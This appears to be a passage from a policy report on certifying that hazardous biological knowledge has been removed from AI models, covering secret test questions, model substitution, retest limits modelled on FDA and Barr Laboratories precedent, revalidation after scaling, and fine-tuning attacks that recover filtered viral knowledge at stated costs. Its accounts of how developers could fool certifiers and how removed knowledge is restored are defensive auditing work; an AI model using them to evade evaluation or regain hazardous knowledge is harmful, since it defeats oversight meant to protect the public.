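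The groups should therefore differ in specialty and, where possible, in the language of the literature they read. Such people are scarce. Translating an existing test is cheaper, but it only shows whether the model reveals the same facts in another language. Having a different company's language model write the second test may not help much either. Ghanem points out that models from different companies often learn from much of the same public text, and cites a finding that models make more similar mistakes as they improve.

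### Questions the developer has seen

A developer who knows the test questions can remove the answers and little else. Researchers have done almost exactly this in legitimate studies of whether unlearning can erase particular facts. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to write sentences paraphrasing the fact behind each of a set of WMDP questions, and used three sentences per question as the text to forget. *RepSelect* (2026) describes the same approach with 189 biology questions, or 567 sentences. A developer who prepared for a certificate this way could pass a test on those questions with a model that still knew most of the subject, and an auditor would find that the developer had followed its documented procedure exactly.

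The obvious remedy is for the certifier to commission its own questions and keep them secret. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how easily secrecy can be lost. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a holdout set. In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal. Neither statement indicates that OpenAI broke it, but a certifier should own its questions and control who sees them so that it doesn't have to depend on such a promise.

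Even then, a developer that runs the test on its own servers can record every question. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents its operator can't read, can prevent this while hiding the model's weights from the tester. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in which an open-source model stood in for Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later evaluation with Google that used unpublished questions from MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, so the method may become routine. For now, it takes special hardware and a lot of work by both parties.

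Without an enclave, the certifier should assume the developer has seen every question asked, and should retire those questions. WMDP's roughly 4,000 questions and its document collections cost over $200,000 to make, or about $50 a question. At that rate, replacing all 3,725 questions in the illustrative schedule each year would cost nearly $190,000, and probably more for questions that can't be guessed. The certifier could save money by reusing the questions with another developer, at some risk of a leak.

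Retired questions can still help catch a developer that trained against them. Suppose a model answers none of 149 retired questions but ten of 149 new ones that are equally hard and cover the same topics. If the developer had treated both sets alike, a split that lopsided would happen less than once in 1,000 tests.

### A different model from the one in use

The certifier may test one model while customers use another. The developer might have fine-tuned the model again after the test, left an output filter on during the test, or deliberately submitted a cleaner copy. Any of these can defeat both checks, because the audited records and test results then describe a different model from the one customers use.

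For a model with published weights, the solution takes almost no effort. The certifier prints the hash of the tested file in the certificate, and anyone who downloads the model can check that the hashes match. But a compressed copy won't match even if it is just as safe, so each version needs its own entry and at least some separate testing.

Customers of a hosted model never see the model file, so they cannot directly confirm that it is the one the certifier tested. Secure hardware can sign a statement of which file it has loaded, but the developer would have to run its service on such hardware and let the certifier check the statements. Zhou and colleagues designed an activation test to catch dishonest providers of unlearning, but they leave this problem to other methods. A check that needs no special hardware is to put the same questions to the tested copy and, through an ordinary customer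 account, to the public service, then compare the pattern of answers. The certifier should mix in everyday questions, because a dishonest developer could recognise the test questions and send them to a different model. This check would catch a crude substitution but could easily miss a small one.

### Borrowed test tools

An auditor who runs the developer's testing software inherits its bugs. If the software cuts off long answers or marks a correct answer as wrong because of its formatting, the developer's exam and the certifier's repeat of it will both appear to show that the knowledge was removed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures instead of validating those a company has chosen. Doing so requires engineers and computing power that a small certifier may lack.

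A simpler precaution is to run the software on a model known to have the knowledge. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model, for example, should score about 43% on the WMDP questions that are hard to guess. If a certifier's copy of the test gives it 25%, the test is broken. Running several tests doesn't replace this precaution if they all depend on the same output. Zhou and colleagues point out that measures of accuracy, confidence and membership aren't separate evidence, because they all come from responses that the provider controls.

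### Secret tests and the right to object

Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for a developer to challenge a failed test. Some questions will have wrong answers in the answer key, or answers that a model could work out from permitted biology, and the developer can't point this out without seeing them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. Showing a developer the whole test would provide that chance, but the test couldn't be used again.

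As a compromise, the certifier could disclose only the questions the model got right, along with its answers, and then retire those questions. If there are three, replacing them costs about $150 and the other 146 stay secret. However, the developer learns which topics revealed the remaining knowledge and could remove those facts alone. Independent experts could instead review the disputed questions in confidence, which keeps the questions secret but requires the developer to accept a verdict on evidence it hasn't seen. Disclosure seems fairer when a refused certificate would block a product, as long as the certifier has enough unused questions on the same topics.

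## Revalidating the pipeline after a change of scale, architecture or data

A certificate covers one model from one version of a pipeline, but developers keep changing both. Revalidation means proving again, in whole or in part, that a pipeline works after something in it has changed. Repeating all of the proof after every small change would take too much time, but without any revalidation a developer would end up relying on tests of a pipeline it no longer uses. Drug regulators handle this by sorting changes according to risk. This is sensible because a change can harm a product in ways the old tests don't cover, as a new manufacturing process did with the blood-pressure drug valsartan.

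### Sorting changes by risk

The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* requires a drug company to tell the FDA about every change to the conditions in its approved application, unless the application already allows for it, and to assess the effects before selling the changed drug. It requires more notice for changes that could do more harm to the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

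| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial (major change) | Get approval before selling the changed drug | A new sterilisation method, or, for some biological drugs, a new cell line or virus-removal method |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA at least 30 days before selling | For some biological drugs, equipment of a different design that leaves the process settings alone |
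| Moderate, in categories the FDA designates | Notify the FDA, then sell as soon as it receives the notice | An extra control that gives more assurance of quality |
| Minimal (minor change) | Describe the change in the next annual report | Replacement equipment of the same design |

By analogy, a new source of training text would be a major change, because the text is the model's source material. Treating extra controls more lightly would be risky for a removal pipeline, where an added step can let more hazardous text through, as the classifier did in the weak *Deep Ignorance* filter. Allowing a change after notice but before approval also depends on being able to reverse it. If the FDA rejects a moderate change after sales have begun, it can order the company to stop selling the drug, but nobody can recall published weights.

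ICH's *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), an internationally agreed guideline known as Q12, recommends a similar division of changes into those that need prior approval, those that need notification and those the company only records. It also introduces established conditions, the legally binding details of a process that a company can't change without a submission to the regulator. A company that understands its process poorly has to list many settings as established conditions, while one that understands it well can list only the most important. A company that can monitor the results closely can commit mainly to results.

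Developers of removal pipelines are in the first position, since neither the filter's settings nor tests of the model reliably show what the model knows. A certifier should therefore treat the keyword list, the classifier and its threshold, the order of the steps and every data source as established conditions. The make of chip that runs the filter could be excluded, as long as the filtered data comes out the same.

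### Approving changes in advance

A company that expects to make a change can get its method for checking the change approved beforehand. Under the ICH guideline, the company submits a protocol that describes the change, the tests it will run and the results that would count as a pass. Once the regulator approves the protocol, the company runs the tests. If the results pass, it can make the change with less notice or a shorter review than usual. If they fail, it must follow the ordinary procedure. Before making the change, it must also check that its original risk assessment still holds.

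The FDA applies the same idea to medical devices that use AI, whose makers often want to retrain them. It set out its policy in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and reissued the guidance in August 2025. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific, testable changes. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and changing the plan usually requires a new submission.

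A developer that adds new English web text every quarter could use such a plan. In it, the developer might commit to keeping the filter unchanged, catching all 300 newly seeded documents, and releasing the updated model only if it answers none of 149 unguessable questions correctly and resists fine-tuning attacks nearly as well as before. A plan to "make the model more capable" would be too vague to approve.

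The standard "as well as before" needs a fixed reference point. If each update may reduce the effort needed to recover the removed knowledge by 10% from the previous version, ten updates can reduce it by 65% without breaking the rule. Under the FDA's guidance, a maker that seeks clearance by comparing a new device with an older one must use the version of the older device that existed before any changes under its plan. A certifier should likewise compare every update with the last model that had a full test.

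ICH excludes changes whose effects only new clinical or other safety data could reveal. Moving to a much larger model seems to be such a change, unless results from smaller models can show how the larger one will behave.

### A larger model

The most detailed evidence on scale comes from protein models. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions, reported training versions of ESM-2 with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. ESM-2 learns by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences, much as a language model learns from text.

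They filtered a database of about 49.5 million protein sequences in four ways, with each broader filter also removing everything the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed proteins from virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.11% of the data. The second removed those from all virus families that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells (0.26%), and the third removed all viral proteins (0.88%). The broadest also removed non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, for a total of 4.77%. They used only the two broadest filters for the 3-billion-parameter model.

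The filters had more effect on larger models. In one test, the models ranked mutations by how much they alter a protein, and the rankings were compared with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the correlation with measurements for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered model but by only 0.071 in the model trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, both gained about 0.23. Filtering therefore removed most of the improvement from scaling on viral proteins and almost none of it on other proteins.

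The drop in performance on the mutation test was statistically significant only at 650 million parameters and above, so a trial with smaller models would have suggested that the filter did nothing. The drop also varied widely between virus families. At the largest size, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the influenza family. A certificate for "viral proteins" based on the average would have greatly overstated the filter's effect for influenza proteins.

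The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed viral sequences until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table shows the results for filling in hidden amino acids in the group of viral proteins for which the study reports that this took the most compute. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the last column is calculated from the number of fine-tuning steps.

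| Parameters | Compute needed to recover | Share of the original training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under 0.05% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 0.25–0.42% |

At the largest model size, recovery takes 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Maiwald and colleagues suggest the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. But if a model with 300 billion parameters needed the same number of tokens, recovery would still cost only about $5,000 to $8,000. These figures leave out the cost of finding the data, which is mostly public for proteins.

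### Do larger models take more effort to restore?

Rathi and Radford found the same growing effect in GPT-2-like language models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trained on data filtered to remove medical content. They measured it by the compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one on medical text. For their largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's training compute when they removed individual tokens, and about 1/30 when they removed whole documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did. Switching from token to document filtering would therefore be a major change, even with a similarly accurate classifier.

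A third group extended the trend to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). They removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp while keeping virology. They suspect that small models improve on a specialist subject mainly by learning general language, which filtering leaves in place, whereas large models gain more from specialist text.

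Rathi and Radford report that larger models need less fine-tuning to recover the removed knowledge, as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share rises with size, and describe their finding as contrary to the earlier result. The two groups may have seen much the same behaviour, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more training text, while the protein models Maiwald and colleagues studied all trained on about 315 billion tokens. Suppose a model ten times larger needs three times as many tokens to recover. The share falls by 70% if its original training was also ten times longer, but triples if the training was the same length.

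The protein result is also less clear for the largest models. The share rose between 150 million and 650 million parameters, but the ranges for 650 million and 3 billion overlap. The largest model may have needed more computing to restore only because it uses about four times as much per token. The researchers trained each model only once.

Roland and colleagues avoided the question by fine-tuning every model on the same sample of about half a million tokens. Larger models recovered less from it, but the sample was also smaller relative to their training data. For the 800-million-parameter model, it was only about one token for every 32,000 in training. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text in their attacks, so this test is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could recover.

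The disagreement doesn't affect a certificate that states how much compute and data an attack used, because those amounts don't depend on how long the model was originally trained.

The agreement between the studies on filtering is encouraging, but it concerns the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. A larger filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still have more of the targeted knowledge than the smaller filtered model that was certified. This happened with the protein models on the mutation test, where the filtered models improved with size but the unfiltered ones improved more. If a certificate sets a fixed limit on how much of that knowledge a model may have, a pass at 7 billion parameters doesn't establish that a 70-billion-parameter model would pass.

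Growing the model can weaken the pipeline in other ways. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they point out that such labelling models become harder to find as the trained models grow. A developer training the most capable model has no better one to label its data. Settings that work at one size may also not work at another. Roland and colleagues saw an unexpected jump in virology performance at 5 billion parameters in models trained with their method, and they attribute it to settings that behaved differently at that size.

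The training data may change along with the model's scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports experiments in which, given enough compute, using no quality filter worked best. That work concerns low-quality text rather than hazardous text, but a developer who stopped filtering for quality as a result would send much unfamiliar material through the hazard filter just as the model grew.

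### Working out the missing facts

A sufficiently capable model might infer removed facts from the ones that remain, and better filtering would not prevent that. The protein study by Maiwald and colleagues has evidence for and against this possibility. When they removed only some virus families from the data for a 650-million-parameter model, the model got worse at those families but hardly at the others. They conclude that the models learned about a family mostly from its own proteins and did not readily generalise from its relatives.

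Training on permitted data still brought back part of the ability. Fine-tuning the largest model with the broadest filter on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins raised its average correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On 16 further sets of viral measurements, unrelated to the fine-tuning data, it closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. The filtered model had probably become better at judging mutations in general, and some of that skill applied to viruses. The cause matters less to a certifier than the result, because a developer could weaken a removal this way without using any forbidden sequences.

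Results on proteins may not carry over to language models, which can reason in words from a textbook to a conclusion it doesn't state. One argument in the LessWrong discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues is that removal is still useful despite this ability, because a model that has to work out virology from material in its prompt uses more computing than one that already knows it. That is plausible, but the argument doesn't include an estimate of how much more.

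A certifier could test whether larger models infer removed facts or learn them from material the filter missed. Experts would pick 50 removed facts that a good student could derive from permitted textbooks and 50 that only an experiment could reveal, and the certifier would test filtered models of increasing size on both sets. If scores rose only on the first set, the models would be inferring the facts. If scores rose on both, a faulty filter would be the more likely cause.

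### New text, new designs and later training

A small new source of text can greatly increase the number of hazardous documents that get past the filter. In the earlier example, the filter misses 2% of a corpus's 10,000 hazardous documents, or 200. If the developer adds a source with 500 more, in a language the keyword list doesn't cover, and the filter misses 90% of those, another 450 get through and the total rises to 650. Roland and colleagues tested a severe version of this by leaving half of their training data unlabelled, so the filter let through all the sensitive text in that half. The filtered model then did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training.

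Roland and colleagues' own method performed better. It adds small modules to the network, steers what the model learns about each sensitive subject into one of them, and then deletes that module. With half the labels missing, the figure was 60%. Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, had not applied the method to its production models.

A new architecture doesn't affect a filter that reads whole documents, because the filter runs before training begins, but it may affect how much the model learns from the documents the filter missed. A token-level filter also depends on how the model splits text into tokens, which is why Rathi and Radford had to relabel their data. Unlearning is more sensitive to a change of architecture, since methods such as representation misdirection act on particular points inside the network, and a new design may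 have no equivalent points. All three scaling studies used transformers, the standard design, and Maiwald and colleagues say they don't know whether their results apply to other families of models.

Reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving long problems, can build abilities that no document contains. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro gained most of its hacking skill in later training of this general kind. Roland and colleagues don't know whether such training would strengthen or weaken the separation their method creates. Rathi and Radford expect that a model with gaps in its knowledge would have to reason at length about a forbidden task. This would help a developer that keeps its weights private, because its monitoring system would have more text in which to spot the task.

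Adding a search tool doesn't change a model's weights, so a certificate that covers only the weights remains valid. But O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract, which a search tool could fetch. A certificate for a service should therefore list the tools that were enabled during the test, and adding a tool should count as a change.

Distillation from an unfiltered model deserves the most suspicion. The developer can filter the text that this teacher model generates, but in many versions of distillation the student model also learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word, and a document filter can't screen those.

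### How much proof each change needs

The table lists the proposed minimum evidence for each change. A small-scale trial means comparing small models trained with the old and new versions of the pipeline, at a size where an unfiltered model clearly has the ability in question. Full revalidation means a new process audit, new seeded documents and a full test of the finished model.

| Change | Likely effect | Smallest sufficient proof | Basis |
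|---|---|---|---|
| New hardware for the same filter | None, if the filtered data is identical | Records only | Judgement |
| More text from an existing source | A few more missed documents | Spot-check, plus seeded documents | Judgement |
| New source or language | A higher miss rate | Small-scale trial, plus seeded documents from the source and a spot-check | Partly evidence (Roland and colleagues, with missing labels) |
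| Documents filtered instead of tokens | Much weaker removal | Full revalidation | Evidence up to 1.8 billion parameters (Rathi and Radford) |
| Larger model | A wider gap from the unfiltered model, but possibly more knowledge in total | Full revalidation | Evidence up to 5 billion parameters, none of it at the largest commercial sizes |
| New architecture, filtered data | Unclear | Small-scale trial and spot-check | Judgement |
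| New architecture, unlearning | The old settings may fail | Full revalidation | Judgement |
| Reasoning training | New skills, some of which may replace removed knowledge | Spot-check with fine-tuning attacks, plus a review of the training tasks | Partly evidence (Moonshot, and Maiwald and colleagues on proteins) |
| Search tool | The tool supplies missing facts | Spot-check with the tool switched on | Evidence from supplied abstracts (O'Brien and colleagues) |
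| Distillation from an unfiltered model | Removed knowledge may return | Full revalidation | Judgement |

A new generation of models usually involves several of these changes at once. ICH expects any protocol that covers several changes to address their cumulative effect. For example, a new language might add 450 hazardous documents that a small model barely learns from but a larger model learns much more from. The certifier should require at least the most demanding proof that any one of the changes calls for, and the small-scale trial should include a run that combines all the changes.

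## What to do when a spot-check fails

A failed spot-check may mean that a model holds hazardous knowledge, or only that something went wrong with the test. A developer will usually prefer to blame the test, and the easiest way to do that is to run it again and hope the model passes. Some drug manufacturers used to retest failed batches in the same way. A federal court condemned the practice in 1993, and the FDA has since published a procedure for investigating failed results.

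### The FDA's procedure

The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) covers laboratory results that fall outside a drug's specifications, such as a test showing too little active ingredient in a tablet. The regulations behind this nonbinding guidance require manufacturers to investigate every such result. They must investigate even after rejecting the batch, because the same fault may have affected other batches.

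The investigation starts in the laboratory. The analyst keeps the tested solutions, and a supervisor reviews the method, the raw data, the calculations and the instruments. They test for any fault they suspect, for example by running the same solution through the instrument again. The manufacturer can discard the result only after finding an error that could reasonably have caused it. The FDA expects such errors to be rare and treats frequent ones as a sign of poor training, badly maintained equipment or careless work.

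If the laboratory finds no error, the manufacturer reviews how it made the batch and checks whether the problem has happened before. It may also retest the original sample, often with a different analyst. A written procedure should set the maximum number of retests in advance, and the manufacturer shouldn't change that number in response to the results.

A passing retest doesn't cancel an unexplained failure. The laboratory has to report every result separately, because an average can hide the problem. The FDA gives the example of a drug that must contain 90% to 110% of the stated amount. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, and so do results of 80%, 85% and 105%, but neither average is a good reason to release the batch. The closely grouped results suggest that the batch is weak, and the scattered ones suggest that the measurements are unreliable.

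A manufacturer can still release a batch after an unexplained failure, but it needs strong evidence. In another FDA example, the first test gives a result of 89.5%, and seven retests give results between 98.8% and 99.1%. The production records show nothing unusual, the process has a good history, and other tests of the batch agree with the retests. The manufacturer might then reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong.

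If the investigation confirms the failure, the manufacturer must reject the batch and extend the investigation to other batches that the same fault may have affected. If an approved drug is already in distribution, the manufacturer must alert the FDA within three working days, unless it can show within that time that the result was invalid.

### The Barr Laboratories ruling

The US District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled against repeated testing in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*. FDA inspectors had criticised Barr, a drug manufacturer, for years. The government argued that a single result outside the specification meant the batch had failed. Barr argued that a batch hadn't failed until further tests confirmed the result. Judge Alfred Wolin accepted neither position. He called it extreme to reject a batch over one bad tablet in a million tested, but he also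 found that Barr had released batches based on selected data.

By the time of the hearing, Barr was investigating failures before retesting. If its laboratory found no error, two more analysts retested the sample, and Barr released the batch if both retests and the average of all three results were within the limits. Wolin rejected this rule because the right amount of retesting depends on the history of the product and the batch. An FDA inspector had testified that passing three tests out of four, or five out of six, would not overcome a failure, but that seven out of eight might.

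In one batch of aspirin with codeine, one of the first ten tablets contained only 64.8% of the stated codeine. Barr tested fifty more, found nothing wrong and released the batch, although the new results didn't explain the low one. Wolin ordered a recall because the product had a history of uneven mixing and Barr had no reason to think the first ten tablets were unrepresentative.

Wolin ordered the recall of 12 of the 15 batches that the government wanted back. He stopped Barr from distributing 24 products until it validated how it made them, but let it keep selling 15 others during validation if it tested the batches properly. The Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported* says that a later consent order required Barr to tell the FDA about every out-of-specification result for reintroduced products until two years after the agency approved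 their validation.

An article in BioPharm International criticizes the ruling, arguing that the court's "peculiar" conclusions and the FDA's response turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one. But the article also describes testing a batch until it passes as the most significant abuse of statistics in the field.

### Why the number of retests matters

Suppose a spot-check catches a defective model 75% of the time. If the certifier allows three independent tries and accepts any pass, the chance that the defective model gets through is

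1 − 0.75³ = 58%

instead of 25%. With ten tries, it is 94%.

Barr's rule was much stricter, since a product that failed once then had to pass two retests. Applied to models, it would let through 30% of defective ones, which is still worse than a single test because only failures get another chance. If the certifier instead ran three tests on every model and required two passes, only 16% of defective models would get through.

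Asking a model the same questions again with random sampling turned off would normally produce the same answers. A retest gives the model another chance to pass if it uses new questions, a fine-tuning attack with a different random starting point, or a slightly altered copy of the model. A developer that keeps adjusting and resubmitting a model is in effect training it to pass the test, so the certifier should count every resubmission towards the limit on retests.

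Refusing all retests would cause the opposite problem. If a test wrongly fails 5% of models that lack the knowledge, the chance of at least one false failure in twenty checks of such models is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

False alarms can also make up a large share of all failures. If 10 of 100 models hold the knowledge, the test correctly fails seven or eight of them and wrongly fails four or five of the other 90. More than a third of the failures are false alarms.

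One solution is to confirm a failure with a second test, planned in advance, that uses new questions. If both tests have a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false failure in twenty checks falls to about 5%. But if each test catches 75% of defective models, only 56% of those models will fail both. The second test should therefore be larger. If it catches 99% of defective models, 74% will fail both, almost as many as fail the first test alone. For a multiple-choice exam, this requires roughly three times as many questions as the first test.

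This works for scores, which vary by chance, but not for a correct answer that a model without the knowledge could hardly have produced. Such an answer is like the weak codeine tablet, because wrong answers to later questions don't explain it. The certifier should investigate it instead of asking more questions to outweigh it.

### Ruling out a faulty test

Before investigating, the certifier should save the exact weights, questions, answers and settings. The table lists the faults most likely to make a model appear to have knowledge it lacks.

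| Possible fault | How to check |
|---|---|
| The answer was guessable | Show the model the options without the question, then ask the question without the options |
| The model had a search tool or a helpful document | Read the tool logs and the full prompt, then repeat the test without them |
| Permitted biology was enough to work out the answer | Ask an expert to derive it from permitted textbooks |
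| The marker was wrong | Have a second expert mark the original answer |
| The tester loaded the wrong model | Compare the hash with the one in the certificate |
| A fine-tuning attack taught the model the answer | Search the attack's training text for it |

Guessing can raise scores considerably, since a model that always chooses the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Removing the answer options prevents this, but some questions make no sense without them. O'Brien and colleagues had to exclude questions with answers such as "all of the above".

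A search tool left on by mistake can have a similar effect, since the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models answered well when given the relevant abstract. If the logs show that the model looked up the answer, the certifier can discard the result and repeat the test with the tool off. The repeat replaces an invalid test, so it shouldn't count towards the limit on retests. But if the certificate covers a service that includes web search, the failure still counts, because the tool was part of what the certifier meant to test.

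Where possible, the certifier should also give the test to a model that never learned the subject. If that model fails in the same way, the test is probably faulty.

Two of the FDA's rules help prevent a certifier from finding faults in a test only when it suits someone. The first is that an analyst who notices an obvious error should record it immediately rather than finish the test to see how it comes out. A tester who discovers halfway through that a search tool is switched on should therefore stop, even if the model is doing badly. The second is that when an instrument turns out to be faulty, the laboratory should set aside all the data from the affected period. If a certifier blames its marking software for a failure, it therefore has to recheck the models that passed with the same software.

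### Finding out what went wrong

Once the certifier has ruled out a faulty test, it needs to know how the model got the knowledge. It can search the training data for text that contains the answer and run the developer's filter on whatever it finds. If the filter flags the text, someone probably skipped the filter or ignored its output. If it doesn't, the developer followed the procedure and it didn't work. If the search finds nothing, the model may have worked out the answer from permitted facts or learned it from a teacher model, or the search may have missed a paraphrase.

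The New Jersey court made a similar distinction in the Barr case. When a process fails even though everyone follows it, the manufacturer has to examine other batches of the product and other products made in a similar way. When a worker makes a mistake or a machine malfunctions, the manufacturer has to examine the other batches that worker or machine handled. The court gave manufacturers thirty business days to investigate.

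| Cause | Related models to investigate | Effect on certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Someone skipped a step | Models trained on the same data, and other runs by the same staff or software | Withdraw those of affected models and keep the rest if records show that the step ran |
| The step ran but didn't work | Every model from that version of the pipeline, including those that passed | Suspend all of them until the certifier has retested the models |
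| Later training added the knowledge | Models that had the same later training | Withdraw those of affected versions, though the parent's may stand |
| The developer falsified records or submitted a different model | All of the developer's models | Suspend all of them |
| Unknown | Every model from that version of the pipeline | Withdraw the failed model's and suspend the others |

A pipeline that doesn't work is a bigger problem than a skipped step, because it undermines the certificates of models that passed. In the earlier example, control risk was 20%, and a model that gave clean answers to 69 questions had a 5.9% chance of still holding the knowledge. If the failure leads the certifier to raise control risk to 80%, the same formula gives such a model a 50% chance, even though its test results haven't changed. Lowering that to 5% would take another 146 clean answers per model.

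A skipped step affects fewer models, but the certifier should find out why the process audit missed it. If the audit relied on a manager's assurance that the filter had run, the certifier should also check every other certificate that depends on a similar assurance.

The developer's intentions also matter. Under the PCAOB's sampling standard, an auditor who discovers fraud ordinarily has to consider wider implications than one who discovers an error. A developer that edited its filter logs for one model may have edited them for others, so the certifier can no longer rely on any record it hasn't checked independently.

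When financial auditors find weak controls at a company, they usually do more substantive testing to compensate. A failed control doesn't always mean the accounts are wrong, since a payment without a signature may still have been properly authorised. A certifier can also do more testing after a minor lapse, such as a missing approval for a change to the keyword list. But more testing can't make up for a filter that never ran, because a clean result would then mainly be a reason to doubt the test.

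### Choosing a remedy

If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the quickest response is to restrict it. The developer can block answers on the subject, turn off fine-tuning for customers or limit access to people it has vetted. These restrictions can take only hours, so it makes sense to impose them during the investigation. But the knowledge remains in the weights, so restrictions can't justify a certificate of removal.

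Retraining with a corrected filter is the most reliable remedy, and how much training must be repeated depends on when the knowledge entered the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then on 50 billion tokens in the annealing stage. If the documents the filter missed were all in the annealing data, a developer that had saved the weights from before annealing would have to repeat only the last 9% of the training. If any were in the earlier data, it would have to start again. A process auditor should therefore check that developers save copies of the weights between stages.

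Unlearning costs far less than retraining from scratch, so many developers would probably try it first. But it may only suppress the knowledge, as circuit breaking did, so the repaired model has to pass tests that use fine-tuning attacks as well as questions. The certifier also needs new questions, in case the developer has seen the old ones.

American regulations let drug manufacturers reprocess a failed batch if it then meets every standard. The New Jersey court accepted that a manufacturer might occasionally need to remix a badly blended powder, but it considered frequent remixing a clear sign that the process was invalid, which also cast doubt on the batches that had passed. Similarly, if a developer needs unlearning after every training run, its filter doesn't work.

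| Remedy | Time and cost | What it does to the knowledge | Can it support a new certificate of removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the hosted model | Hours or days, at little cost | Blocks access to it | No |
| Unlearn | Days or weeks, at moderate cost | Removes or suppresses it | Only if the model withstands fine-tuning attacks |
| Repeat the last stage of training | A small part of the original cost | Removes it if it entered in that stage | Yes, after a full test |
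| Retrain from scratch | The full original cost | Never lets it in, if the new filter works | Yes, after a full test |

The times and costs in the table are rough estimates. A retrained or unlearned model is a new model and needs its own certificate, and a corrected pipeline needs revalidation. The developer should also return to full testing of every release for a while. Barr's consent order suggests also requiring the developer to report every failed test during that period, including internal tests.

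### Weights that the developer has already published

None of these remedies reaches copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, warns that there is no way to roll back every copy of a model once its weights are public. Drug recalls are imperfect too, but manufacturers have batch numbers and shipping records, and drugs are eventually used up or expire. A model file doesn't wear out, and anyone can copy it to a computer with no internet connection. Hosting sites can use hashes to find and remove exact copies, but compressed and fine-tuned versions have different hashes.

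The developer can still take down its download page and publish a corrected version. Most honest users will probably switch, but people who want the hazardous knowledge have a strong reason to keep the old file, and a public warning might help them find it. The certifier should therefore announce that it has withdrawn the certificate but tell only the authorities what hazardous knowledge remains in the model.

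When a model's weights will be published, more of the testing has to happen before publication. Suppose each check uses 69 questions and catches 75% of defective models. If the certifier checks a hosted model once before release and twice afterwards, 1.6% of defective models pass all three checks, assuming the misses are independent. With published weights, the later checks come too late, so the 25% of defective models that pass the first check can't be recalled. To reduce that to 1.6%, the certifier would have to ask about 206 questions before publication. The total is about the same, but the developer can't spread the testing over the model's life.

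A developer could also offer the model only through its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights. During that time, the certifier could keep attacking a copy of the weights, and the developer could still withdraw the model if an attack succeeded.

### Mistakes discovered after certification

Financial auditors sometimes learn after signing a report that the accounts were wrong. Under AS 2905, the American standard for this situation, the auditor has to find out whether the problem existed on the date of the report and would have changed it. If so, and people are still relying on the report, the company should tell them. If the company refuses, the auditor should ordinarily notify regulators and known users that they can no longer rely on the report.

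A certifier could decide whether to withdraw a certificate by asking whether the knowledge was in the weights when it certified the model. Suppose it certifies a model in March, and in June someone discovers a prompt that draws out the forbidden knowledge. The knowledge was already in the weights in March, so the certificate was wrong and the certifier should withdraw it. If instead a customer put the knowledge back in May by fine-tuning the model on virology papers, the certificate for the original weights can stand. If someone discovers a cheaper fine-tuning attack in June, the certifier would have to correct the stated recovery cost, but would withdraw the certificate only if the new cost were low enough to suggest that the knowledge had been there all along.

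### Whether the law requires a report

Three American states have passed laws that cover incident reporting for the most advanced AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). One of them, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

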